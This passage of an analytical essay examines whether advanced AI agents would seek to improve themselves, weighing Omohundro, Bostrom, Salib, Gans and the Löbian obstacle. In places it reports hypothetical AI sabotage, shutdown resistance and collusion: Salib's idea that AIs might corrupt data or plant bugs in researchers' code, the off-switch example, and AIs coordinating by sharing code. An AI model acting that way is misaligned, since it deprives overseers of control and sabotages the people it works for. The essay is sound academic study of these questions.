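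Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that nothing follows from this about how an agent will behave. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. The commuter who leaves the pill likewise maximises a function that gives 1 to leaving it.

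Grace (2021) offers two replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The first is that an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out any other. The second is that an agent whose actual preferences conflict isn't coherent, even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits what it does.

Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move once the couple agrees. Grace also imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original. The program has a reason to change if it really prefers both better memberships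 and saving money but weighs these inconsistently, though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

Grace thinks agents who resolve such conflicts will usually end up with similar but more consistent preferences, and will waste less effort. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She therefore expects coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

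Grace's argument only partly supports the pursuit claim. Making one's preferences more consistent to reduce waste is itself a form of self-improvement, and Grace assumes that the agent or its creator can notice the incoherence, cares about it and can make changes. If the agent has to do this itself, the argument can't show that indifferent agents will start improving themselves, because it assumes they already want to. Grace also mentions two routes to coherence that don't depend on the agent's attitude. Designers or selection may favour coherent agents, and coherent agents may do better in competition.

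An agent can also be indifferent to its own skill without being incoherent. Grace accepts that a creature that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is under no internal pressure to change. Similarly, a commuter who consistently treats a 98% chance of being on time as good enough has no conflict to resolve. If she wishes she were late less often but still doesn't take the pill, she does have a conflict, and Grace's argument gives her a reason to take it.

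### An agent revolted by changing itself

An agent might be averse to improving itself, not just indifferent to it. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro expected a robot with a revulsion against altering its own code to get around it by building proxy agents. He thought the robot might also add a layer of software on top of its own code and make its changes there, and he said there are "a million ways to get around constraints".

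Whether Omohundro is right depends on whether the revulsion is part of the agent's goals or an obstacle to them. A woman who is terrified of flying but wants to visit her sister in Sydney may take a sedative or go by ship. The fear is in her way, and she would be glad to lose it. But a runner who wants to win without drugs doesn't look for someone else to dope on her behalf, and if a pill could remove her objection to doping, she wouldn't want that pill either. Omohundro describes the revulsion as a change to the system's goals, but he then expects the system to treat it as the frightened traveller treats her fear.

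Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, minus 100 for each change it makes to its own code. One rewrite would win it 60 more games but lower its utility by 40, so it declines. If it can instead build a separate machine that plays on its behalf with the better code, and the utility function counts those wins, it gains 60 with no penalty. It builds the machine, as Omohundro predicted, although it isn't working around its goals, because the designers penalized only changes to its own code.

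Now suppose the function subtracts 100 for any deliberate increase in the robot's ability to win, including through proxies and added layers of software. Building the separate machine would then also lower the robot's utility by 40, so the robot has no reason to do it. It has no reason to remove the revulsion either, because the improvements that followed would make things worse by its present standards. Omohundro said in the same talk that systems will want to preserve their utility functions, apart from a few odd cases.

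The penalty must be broad, and it must also be greater than anything the robot could gain by improving. If a rewrite would win 1,000 more games, the robot will go ahead despite a penalty of 100.

Such a goal would be hard to write. The robot has to remember the position on the board and may need to learn an opponent's habits, so its designers would have to decide which changes to its memory count as improving itself. If they forbid too much, it can hardly play, but a looser rule may let it become far stronger by permitted means. Omohundro's pessimism is a reasonable warning about this. But a robot with a broad and strong enough aversion would have a goal, could be as capable as its designers had made it, and would not try to become more capable. It is a counterexample to the strict universal claim, though such an unusual agent barely weakens the claim about what agents do by default.

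## When improvement endangers the goal

An agent with no aversion to improving itself might still refuse to improve, because it wants its goal achieved. Suppose the chess robot values only winning, and someone offers it a new mind that plays far better but may not care about chess. If the robot accepts, it may soon stop trying to win.

Omohundro expected such a robot to study itself carefully and then go ahead with improving itself. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. He borrows his premises from people who fear that advanced AI will harm humanity. They hold that a highly capable system could have any goal, that almost any goal gives it a reason to seek resources and resist being switched off, and that it is hard to align a system, meaning to give it the goals its creator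 intends. Salib points out that these premises also apply when the creator is an AI.

### A paperclip maker builds a successor

Salib imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel AI starts taking apart the hardware the paperclip AI runs on. The paperclip AI tries to disable the steel AI, which destroys it because it couldn't collect steel if it were disabled.

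The paperclip maker could give its successor the same goal and still create a rival. Its objective function, the formula that scores its results during training, is written in code and can be copied exactly, but Salib distinguishes copying a goal from sharing it. If the formula counts only the clips each machine makes itself, the two machines will compete for steel, and the successor will be better at getting it. Two brothers who each want to inherit the family farm have copies of one goal, but only one can succeed. Parents who both want their daughter to be happy share a goal, because whatever achieves it for one achieves it for the other. Salib expects most AI goals to be like the brothers', since a system learns little from rewards for what others do.

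The paperclip maker might instead tie both machines to a single score that rises with every clip, or rewrite its own program and so become the successor. Salib replies that perhaps neither machine cares about the score. A system can come to value something that tended to accompany a high score in training, rather than the score itself, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

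A machine trained to make paperclips may come to value bending metal into clips. If it trains a successor on the same score, the successor may find that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first machine values bending, so it would regard the result as a failure. The first machine can't simply copy its values into the successor, because training has spread them across billions of numbers that are very hard to interpret.

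The keys experiment shows that training can produce goals nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that a capable agent would lose its goals by changing itself, because such an agent already has goals and can test each change before keeping it.

### Three capacities in six possible orders

According to Salib, whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on whether it can improve itself, recognize that the improved system might not share its goals, and align that system with those goals. He considers every order in which these three abilities could appear.

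| Order of appearance | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Starts improving, stops when it sees the risk, and resumes once it can align |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align |
| See the risk, align, improve | Improves as soon as it is able to |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it is able to |
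| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it is able to |

The AI turns down an improvement it could make only in the two orders where alignment comes last.

Salib expects AI to develop easier abilities before harder ones. He thinks seeing the risk of self-improvement is the easiest, followed by improving itself and then alignment. An AI that sets out to improve itself must already know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue goals in unexpected ways. Seeing the danger takes little more than that, while improving itself also takes expert knowledge of machine learning. There seem to be far more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned, so an AI looking for a safe improvement would probably find many unsafe ones first. Salib adds that most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, only a few can build better AI, and nobody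 has solved alignment.

The first step of this ranking is the most doubtful. Many students start university wanting to become more capable without considering that they may leave with different values, although they could easily understand this if someone explained it. An agent may likewise be able to understand a risk but not think of it when it matters.

Salib predicts from the ranking that AI progress will level off for a time once systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He expects these systems to understand the danger but to find alignment about as hard as people do. His condition makes the prediction hard to test, because developers can keep training better models whatever existing models prefer. A system that understood the danger, was free to refuse and still helped build its successor would be much stronger evidence against him than continued progress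 alone.

### How much risk is worth taking

An expected-utility maximiser could have reason to build a successor that might not share its goal, because it would weigh that risk against the gain. Suppose the paperclip maker will produce a million clips as it is. An improved version would produce ten million if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. Improving is then worthwhile if the goal has more than a 10% chance of surviving. If the improved version could make a billion clips, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough.

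The commuter, by contrast, already arrives on time on 98% of mornings, and no improvement can take her above 100%. If losing the goal meant never going to work again, she should accept a change only if she were more than 98% sure of keeping the goal. The danger Salib describes is therefore a strong reason for an agent to refuse improvement if it is already doing well, but a much weaker one if it can always achieve more, like his paperclip maker.

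These sums understate the danger for two reasons. First, an agent whose goal has changed may work against the original goal, which is worse than doing nothing. A bodyguard who came to hate his client would be more dangerous to her than no bodyguard. Second, small risks add up. If each of 1,000 changes has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of altering the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

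### Gans's economic model

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) had already modelled a paperclip maker that refuses one kind of improvement. In his model, a more powerful agent can take everything a weaker one owns without losing anything itself, and the paperclip maker starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals, and that it can gain power only by employing one that specialises in accumulating power.

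The specialist's only goal is power, and it spends every resource on getting more. If the paperclip maker switched it on, the paperclip maker would be weaker than the specialist, lose all its resources and make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off. But it does switch on AIs that specialise in research, because in the model they gain no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. Gans's agent therefore does seek to improve itself, and refuses only help from AIs that could take its resources.

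Salib calls the model's assumptions strong and describes them a little differently. In his version, an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower models that specialise in accumulating power, and it can't solve the alignment problem. Gans doubts that the paperclip maker could succeed by giving the specialist the goal of handing over what it gains, because the specialist could never be certain that it had enough power and would keep using resources to get more. He also accepts that the result would not hold if an AI could learn and change while remaining committed to its original goal. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* also says, for a wider audience, that the reassuring result depends on AIs having to rewrite themselves to improve.

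### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Many improvements seem to carry no risk to an agent's goals. A program on a faster chip makes the same decisions sooner, and buying reading glasses doesn't change what a man wants.

Salib accepts that better hardware would be a relatively safe improvement, but points out that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people would probably notice. He also thinks that a large enough increase in speed could change an agent's priorities. A human mind running on a very fast computer, for example, would find the slow outside world hard to deal with and might lose interest in it. This is plausible if the mind runs a thousand times faster, but less so if it runs twice as fast, which would already be a considerable improvement.

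An agent could also make exact copies of itself to share the work. Salib's distinction between copied and shared goals matters again here, because a million copies of an agent that wants to be the one bending metal would compete with one another. Even copies that shared a goal might together do things that none of them wanted, as members of governments and companies do. An agent could limit the danger by building copies that shut down after a single task.

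Another reply is that simple goals are easier to pass on, since it should be easier to check that a successor wants paperclips than that it wants a just society. If so, Salib's argument would deter agents with complicated goals more than those with simple ones. But bending metal and casting it are both simple goals, and his paperclip maker still ends up with a successor that has the wrong one. The difficulty there is finding out what a mind values, and that isn't necessarily easier when the mind has few values.

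Finally, an agent might prove that a change is safe before making it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Some changes need only a modest proof. For example, before replacing a sorting routine with a faster one, the agent can prove that both always give the same answer. Rice's theorem shows that no program can answer such questions about every possible program, but an agent needs answers only about the changes it makes. It is harder to prove that a successor is trustworthy when it will reason better than the agent.

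### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts only when it has proved the action safe may consider a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The agent can't check the successor's proofs beforehand, because it wants the successor to find proofs that it hasn't found itself. It therefore has to prove that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts this with the easier task of accepting a single judgement about a particular action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem as trusting one's future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do.

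If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent in effect has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. For example, it must prove the sentence "If I can prove that this bridge is safe, then it is safe." The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove this sentence only if it can already prove that the bridge is safe. An agent that could prove such a sentence about every claim could therefore prove every claim, including both that the bridge is safe and that it is unsafe, so its proofs would be worthless.

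Löb's result follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the agent's system proves the sentence about the bridge, and we add the assumption that the bridge is unsafe. The enlarged system can then prove that the original system has no proof that the bridge is safe. The enlarged system thereby proves its own consistency, because the added assumption produces a contradiction only if the original system can prove that the bridge is safe. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so the original system can prove that the bridge is safe.

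Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can avoid it by building a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each agent in a line of successors has to use a weaker theory than the one before. The successors could therefore prove less and less, even though they were supposed to become better reasoners.

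The obstacle gives Salib less support than it might seem. An agent of this kind can't prove that its present reasoning is sound either, so the lack of a proof is not a reason to prefer its present self to an improved one. Agents can also rely on evidence instead of proof. A medical student can't prove that she will have good judgement as a surgeon, but she can go by what training did for others.

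Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch results on when agents that maximise expected utility will keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces full proof with approximate trust over a limited period, and concludes that the formal obstacles limit repeated self-improvement without ruling it out. But an agent that needs only 99% confidence still needs evidence for it, which is hard to get if nobody can read the successor's goals.

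### If ninety-nine agents in a hundred refuse

Suppose 99 agents in every 100 refuse to build a more capable successor because it might not share their goals. The hundredth may build one anyway, because it doesn't care what the successor wants or wrongly believes the successor will share its goals. If each agent independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all 100 would refuse is only about 37%.

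This is a good argument that someone will build a more capable agent, but it doesn't support the pursuit claim, because it assumes that nearly all agents with goals decline to improve. However, one reckless agent can change what the others should do. If another agent's successor is likely to take all the steel, the paperclip maker gains nothing by declining to improve, and even a small chance that its own successor will want paperclips may be worth taking.

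Salib replies that AI systems may be better than people at coordinating to restrain themselves. They might show one another their code, and a system could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There may also be few of them at first, and the first will have no others to coordinate with. He suggests that they might even corrupt data or add bugs to researchers' code to stop people from building better AI. He also notes that the situation may be a stag hunt, in which each player is happy to cooperate as long as the rest do, rather than a true arms race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do.

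Salib's proposal that AIs reassure one another by showing their code conflicts with his earlier argument. It works only if they can understand the code, as he acknowledges in a note, yet he expects AIs to refuse improvement because nobody can read a mind's goals in its code. If AIs could read one another's goals well enough to trust each other, they could probably check a successor's goals too, and would have less reason to refuse. Coordination would still be easier among a few agents or exact copies, though Salib accepts that it might break down as the number of capable systems grew.

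### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

Salib's argument assumes that an agent will try to preserve its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires this. They point out that defenders of instrumental convergence rely only on instrumental rationality, which doesn't cover choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent can work towards a goal for as long as it has that goal, and once it drops the goal, it no longer needs the means to achieve it.

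A critic illustrates the argument with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic says she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she wanted the wall to be blue and knew it wouldn't be unless she kept the goal. If she had thrown away her only brush, everyone would agree she had made a mistake.

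*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* accepts that agents normally shouldn't give up means they will need, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself. Marian's unfinished wall is a failure only by the standard of a goal she no longer has.

The disagreement is partly about how an agent judges the future. Let *V*₀ be what it values now, *V*ₜ what it will value at time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) judges the whole future by its present values, so if it wants a blue wall, it will press the button. An agent that maximises the sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it would want to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. Southan says the argument concerns what rationality requires, doesn't predict what agents will do, and doesn't depend on a particular utility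 function.

Given this argument, Salib cannot say that every rational agent *must* refuse a change that might alter its goals. He can still say that an agent will refuse if it judges the future by its present values and considers the risk too high. Gallow found a bias towards keeping one's present desires, which supports this weaker claim.

The timing problem also doesn't affect Salib's example of the steel collector. The paperclip maker still exists, and still wants paperclips, when the steel collector it created starts taking it apart, so it made an ordinary mistake about means. The problem arises only when an agent changes itself. Even then, the problem doesn't support the view that rationality requires self-improvement, because an agent that may drop a goal without error doesn't have to prepare to pursue it.

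### When others know what an agent can do

An improvement can also harm an agent whose goals stay the same, because other agents may react to the improvement. Good's theorem about free information doesn't cover cases where others change their behaviour because the agent has become better informed.

Suppose a woman inherits a painting that is equally likely to be genuine or a copy. If it is genuine, it is worth 100 to her and 120 to a dealer. If it is a copy, it is worth nothing to either of them. Neither can tell which it is, so on average the painting is worth 50 to her and 60 to him. They agree on a price of 55, and each gains 5.

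Now suppose she takes a free course that teaches her to recognise a copy, and the dealer knows this. If he offers less than 100, she will sell only if the painting is a copy, so he would be paying for something worthless. If he offers 100 or more, she will sell either way, but the painting is worth only 60 to him on average. He therefore makes no offer, and she keeps a painting worth 50 on average, which leaves her 5 worse off than if she had not taken the course.

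| What she can tell | Her average result | The dealer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 5 |
| Whether it is a copy, and the dealer knows this | 50 | 0 |
| Whether it is a copy, but the dealer doesn't know this | 77.5 | −27.5 |

In the bottom row, the dealer still offers 55. She sells him the painting if it is a copy and keeps it if it is genuine. Her new skill is valuable as long as he doesn't know about it.

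She could try to restore the original deal by promising to sell for 55 whatever she discovers. But the dealer knows that if the painting is genuine, she will gain 45 by breaking the promise. If she could change her goals so that she cared more about keeping her word than about the 45, and show him that she had, he would buy and she would get 55 again. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions this kind of exception to goal preservation: an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

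Threats can have the same effect. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximiser has a reason to obey. An agent can therefore serve its present goal by giving it up. Neither Salib's argument nor the usual case for goal preservation accounts for this possibility.

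Other abilities can put people off too. An employer may reject an overqualified applicant because he expects her to leave within months, and a company may not show its designs to a partner that has learned how to copy them. But this happens only when others know about the ability and have something to fear from it. Often they stand to gain from it instead, as the dealer's customers do when they come to him because he can tell a genuine painting from a copy.

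## What "sufficiently advanced" adds to the claim

A defender of the claim might say that the commuter doesn't count because she isn't sufficiently advanced, and that a more advanced paperclip maker would have found a safe way to improve itself. Whether these are good answers depends on what "sufficiently advanced" means.

Suppose a toxicologist says that a sufficiently large dose of any substance is fatal. If "sufficiently large" means "large enough to kill", the statement is true by definition. If it means a kilogram, anyone who eats a kilogram of potatoes and survives refutes it. But if he means only that every substance has a fatal dose, without saying how large, nobody can refute him by surviving a particular dose, because he can always reply that a larger one would be fatal.

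"Sufficiently advanced" is unclear in the same way. We can compare its possible meanings by asking what observation would show the claim to be false under each one.

### Advanced by definition

Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that his argument applied to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all those the speakers there had discussed. He used "intelligent system" to mean one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A system that doesn't improve itself when that is its best option isn't fully intelligent by that definition. No system could then refute the claim, because failing to improve would show that it wasn't the kind of system he meant.

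Muehlhauser relied on a similar definition in his dialogue with Goertzel. Goertzel asked why agents should pursue whatever is useful to them. Muehlhauser answered that systems are intelligent because they work out plans that will probably fulfil their final goals, instead of following fixed rules, and that they will therefore pursue the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

He then suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", which is roughly an agent's ability to bring about what it prefers, across many possible preferences and environments. This is an improvement because an observer could in principle measure optimization power without knowing whether the agent tries to become more able. A top surgeon might have a great deal of this power and no plans to acquire more. Goertzel thought the term would explain little about a superhuman mind, and compared it to a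 dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power".

In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) instead calls an AI sufficiently advanced once it is smart enough that people need to start thinking about the difficulty under discussion. This definition is sensible for deciding when to take precautions. Parents need to lock the medicine cupboard once their child can climb, whether or not the child will ever want to open it. But if the difficulty is that an AI might try to improve itself, the definition only picks out the AIs that might, which is no reason to think that they will.

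### A level of ability that someone can measure

Yudkowsky illustrates his definition with an AI that tries to stop people from pressing its off-switch. He thinks people probably don't need to worry about this until the AI knows that it has an off-switch and that pressing it would keep the AI from achieving its other goals. An examiner could test for that knowledge without waiting to see whether the AI resists.

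LessWrong's page on advanced agents describes two abilities that would together make such resistance possible. One is understanding the big picture, including that there is a wider world and that programmers can change the AI's goals. The other is planning across unrelated fields. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can learn from the other to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure.

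Self-improvement also requires some self-knowledge. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on instrumental convergence, a program won't automatically see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more with more resources. The entry adds that, even without this understanding, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led programmers to add computing power if the system then does better.

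With a threshold of this kind, the claim is factual. The universal version is false if even one agent above the threshold has goals and doesn't try to improve itself, and the default version is false if such agents are common. If the threshold is a grasp of the big picture and the ability to plan across fields, most adults are above it.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) test Omohundro's thesis against human behavior. They point out that people don't often try to become more rational, and that some avoid it on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. Others give up some of their mental ability for pleasure, and many reject high-powered careers.

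Omohundro cited people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, and in Memphis he mentioned an $8 billion self-improvement industry. Even if Americans had spent all of that money, they would have spent less than $30 each. Education would have been a better example, though much of it is compulsory. Armstrong and his colleagues argue that if people who want to improve are evidence for the thesis, people who don't must be evidence against it, unless Omohundro's idea of self-improvement is too narrow.

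They conclude that the thesis must also assume either that superintelligent AIs would have different motives from much of the human race, or that ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. They find this assumption plausible but say Omohundro's paper offers no real evidence for it.

In reply, one of their readers dismissed Cotton's attitude as a weird product of religion, which is unconvincing unless we can tell in advance which agents are weird. Another pointed out that people may be making sensible choices under constraints that few AIs would face, such as short working lives, mental decline in middle age and a strong preference for rewards that come soon.

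This second reply is much better because it makes predictions. If short careers deter people from learning, people with forty working years left should study more than people with five. Young people do study more than old people, which gives the reply some support. But the reply makes the claim depend on what improvement requires and how much time the agent has, as well as on how advanced the agent is.

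A defender can also set the threshold above human ability. Human examples then no longer serve as evidence, including both the commuter, who counted against the claim, and people who take evening courses, who counted in its favour. The claim becomes a forecast about agents more capable than any person, and tests on AI models can check it only once the models are above the threshold.

Wherever the threshold is set, it has to cover breadth as well as strength. Chess programs play far better than any human, but improving themselves isn't among the moves they compare. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, argues more generally that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search.

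The post goes further and says that assuming designers had included actions in the wider world would beg the question. If someone taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants, it would be unsurprising for the drone to kill its opponent.

The point about narrow programs is right, but the charge of begging the question is mistaken. A program that can act in the wider world could improve itself but may not choose to. Similarly, a person playing chess could steal a better computer to help her, but hardly anyone does. How often such programs choose to improve themselves is therefore still a factual question.

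### Noticing a reason and acting on it

Bostrom makes the more modest claim that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons. He focuses on superintelligent agents because predictions based on these reasons become more useful as intelligence increases.

One could test this by comparing agents that have the same goals and opportunities but differ in ability. If the more capable agents were no better at spotting useful improvements, Bostrom would be wrong. London's commuters offer some support for the idea, since some of them had a faster route available and hadn't noticed it.

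A more advanced agent should be better at recognizing good reasons to improve itself, but also good reasons not to. A more capable coffee drinker would work out sooner that the benefits of practice would take years to outweigh the effort. A more capable paperclip maker would be more likely to foresee that its successor might have different goals. Greater intelligence should help an agent choose what best serves its goals, which may or may not be self-improvement.

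The Alignment Forum's entry has a useful comparison with chess, where two very strong engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way. This doesn't mean that strong engines are built to favor particular moves. An engine that has defended its pawns in game after game will still sacrifice one when doing so gives it the best chance of checkmate. Similarly, an agent that has improved itself many times may stop when something else would serve its goal better.

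### Why the ablest agent may have the least to gain

Suppose an agent cares only about maximising expected utility. An improvement would halve its chance of failure, but making the improvement would reduce its utility by 1% of what achieving the goal is worth to it.

| Chance of success now | Chance after improving | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 24 points |
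| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 4 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point | 0 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | −0.5 points |

The agent with a 50% chance of success should certainly improve. The one with a 99% chance should decline, although it is the ablest of the four and the improvement works just as well for it. In general, if *s* is the chance of success and *c* is the cost as a share of the goal's value, the improvement is worthwhile only if

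(1 − *s*) / 2 > *c*

An agent that starts with a 50% chance of success and can buy the same improvement repeatedly will buy it five times, raising its chance to about 98.4%. It will then stop, because it is already so likely to achieve its goal that a sixth improvement would add less than 0.8 points and cost 1.

The calculation also refutes the claim that every agent above some unknown level of ability will seek to improve, which no single counterexample could do because the level is unspecified. If an agent can fully achieve its goal and an improvement has a fixed downside, raising the agent's ability eventually makes it less interested in improving. Refusing the improvement then maximises its expected utility, so a more intelligent agent would not avoid refusing as a mistake.

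Some tasks have a limit that an agent can reach. LessWrong's page gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a player can work out every possible game. Once a player never makes a mistake, more computing power can't improve its moves. As an exception, the page mentions that a player facing a human might also try distraction or bribery.

### If improvement becomes cheap

A defender can reply that improvement will take less effort as agents become abler. Bostrom makes this argument about resources. Once a civilisation can build a spacecraft that copies itself, one successful launch would be enough to colonise much of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have reason to gather distant resources, which it could use to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. He thinks the agent might keep gathering resources indefinitely,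 even if each addition was worth much less than the last, because each would also take less effort to obtain.

The same could be true of self-improvement, but the cost would have to fall fast enough. In the example, the gain halves each time the agent improves. If the cost halves too, each improvement is worth 25 times what it costs, and the agent never has a reason to stop. If the cost falls by only 30% each time, the agent will stop after ten improvements, when its chance of failure is about one in 2,000.

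Whether the drawbacks of self-improvement shrink fast enough as agents advance is a factual question about each kind of agent. They may even grow, since an agent will usually make the easiest improvements first. As Gallow points out, what counts as a drawback also depends on what the agent wants, so high intelligence alone doesn't show that the drawbacks are small. This version of the claim would be false if, as agents become more capable, the next worthwhile improvement takes up a larger share of their resources.

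### Goals without a ceiling

The gains shrink in the table because nothing can succeed more than 100% of the time. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has no such limit. Suppose it can become 10% faster by spending 1% of its remaining time on better methods. It will then calculate 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 times as many digits as it otherwise would. An agent on course for a million digits gains 89,000 and one on course for a billion gains 89 million, so the more capable agent has just as good a reason to improve.

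Even this agent may eventually stop improving itself if improvements become harder to find. Suppose each improvement takes 1% of the remaining time. The first makes the agent 10% faster, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The fourth adds 1.25% and is barely worthwhile, and the fifth would add about 0.6%, which doesn't make up for the time it takes.

A deadline can also stop an agent from improving itself. If becoming 10% faster takes a week, the agent needs more than 11 weeks left for this to increase its output. With exactly 11, it would spend one week learning and ten weeks working at 1.1 times its old speed, and finish with the same number of digits as it would have without the improvement.

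Bostrom describes a special case in which an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. That agent would have much stronger reasons to improve itself, because being first might give it a decisive advantage.

For example, suppose a paperclip maker can produce a million clips as it is, or a trillion if it becomes the first superintelligence. If improving itself gives it a one-in-1,000 chance of being first, the attempt is worth a billion clips on average. That is a thousand times what it can make now, so it should be willing to give up all its current output to try.

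Both conditions are necessary for this result. An agent that wants only a million clips gains nothing from the same opportunity. Bostrom says that an agent with unlimited ambitions but no chance of being first might find nothing left to colonise. He also warns that other powerful agents complicate an agent's reasons in ways that nobody fully understands. His argument assumes that the agent will keep its goal while it changes, which Salib doubts.

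So Bostrom's case supports a strong claim about a small class of agents. He calls the case special, and it doesn't represent all advanced agents.

### Agents that lose out to competitors

Alternatively, agents that don't improve themselves may disappear. Suppose a region has 100 bakeries of equal size. One keeps improving its methods and grows by 10% a year, while the other 99 are content with theirs and grow by 5%. After about 99 years, the improving bakery sells as much bread as all the others combined. If customers eventually abandon the others, only the bakery that improves itself will survive.

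The population of bakeries has changed, but no agent in it has acquired a new goal, and nobody at the other 99 had to want to improve. The argument that one agent in a hundred might build a successor when the others refuse is also about populations. We can use such arguments to predict which agents will be common, but they don't show that having a goal leads an agent to improve itself.

Bostrom reasoned from what is useful to agents to what they will probably pursue. Goertzel thought this step assumed that a process similar to natural selection had created and selected the agents. Careful engineers, or some process nobody has thought of yet, might produce agents of a different kind. Goertzel had earlier made a similar objection to Omohundro's case for the drives, which he said depended on competition.

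Muehlhauser agreed that a population of separate, competing AIs was unlikely, but said he had never thought the argument required one. Omohundro's Memphis talk supports him. Omohundro said that economic competition and evolution can put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, whereas a system that examines its own structure can look for every possible weakness and remove it in advance.

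Goertzel was therefore wrong if he meant that Omohundro's argument relied on rivals. But Omohundro was describing a system that already examines and improves itself. For an agent that doesn't, something else has to start the process, and competition is an obvious candidate.

Goertzel also complained that the phrase "wide range" was "somewhat weaselly". If Bostrom had said that his instrumental values help with nearly all feasible goals in nearly all feasible situations, Goertzel would have been more willing to accept that many agents will pursue them. But he would have denied that the values help so widely. The criticism is fair, because the claim that ability is useful is easiest to defend when it allows for many exceptions, and an agent with a particular goal may be one of them.

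An observer could test the competitive version of the claim by following a population of rivals to see whether the share that improve themselves rises. It won't always rise. Sea squirts compete with one another, yet natural selection favoured larvae that digest part of their brains. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest that a group of agents might also agree to forgo becoming more rational for the sake of cohesion.

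Competition can't fully explain self-improvement in Bostrom's first superintelligence either. It might improve quickly at first to stay ahead of its rivals. But Bostrom notes that an agent without serious rivals isn't in an arms race, so once it has beaten them, only its own goals can give it a reason to keep improving.

### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted", from Omohundro's definition of a drive, is a second hedge and needs the same test as the first.

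If anything that keeps an agent from improving itself counts as counteracting the drive, including serious drawbacks to improving, other goals and contentment, no agent could refute the claim. An agent that didn't improve would show only that something had counteracted the drive. We can test the claim that a ball rolls downhill unless something stops it, because physicists can list the things that stop balls and measure their effects. Without a similar list for agents, we can't test the claim about the drive.

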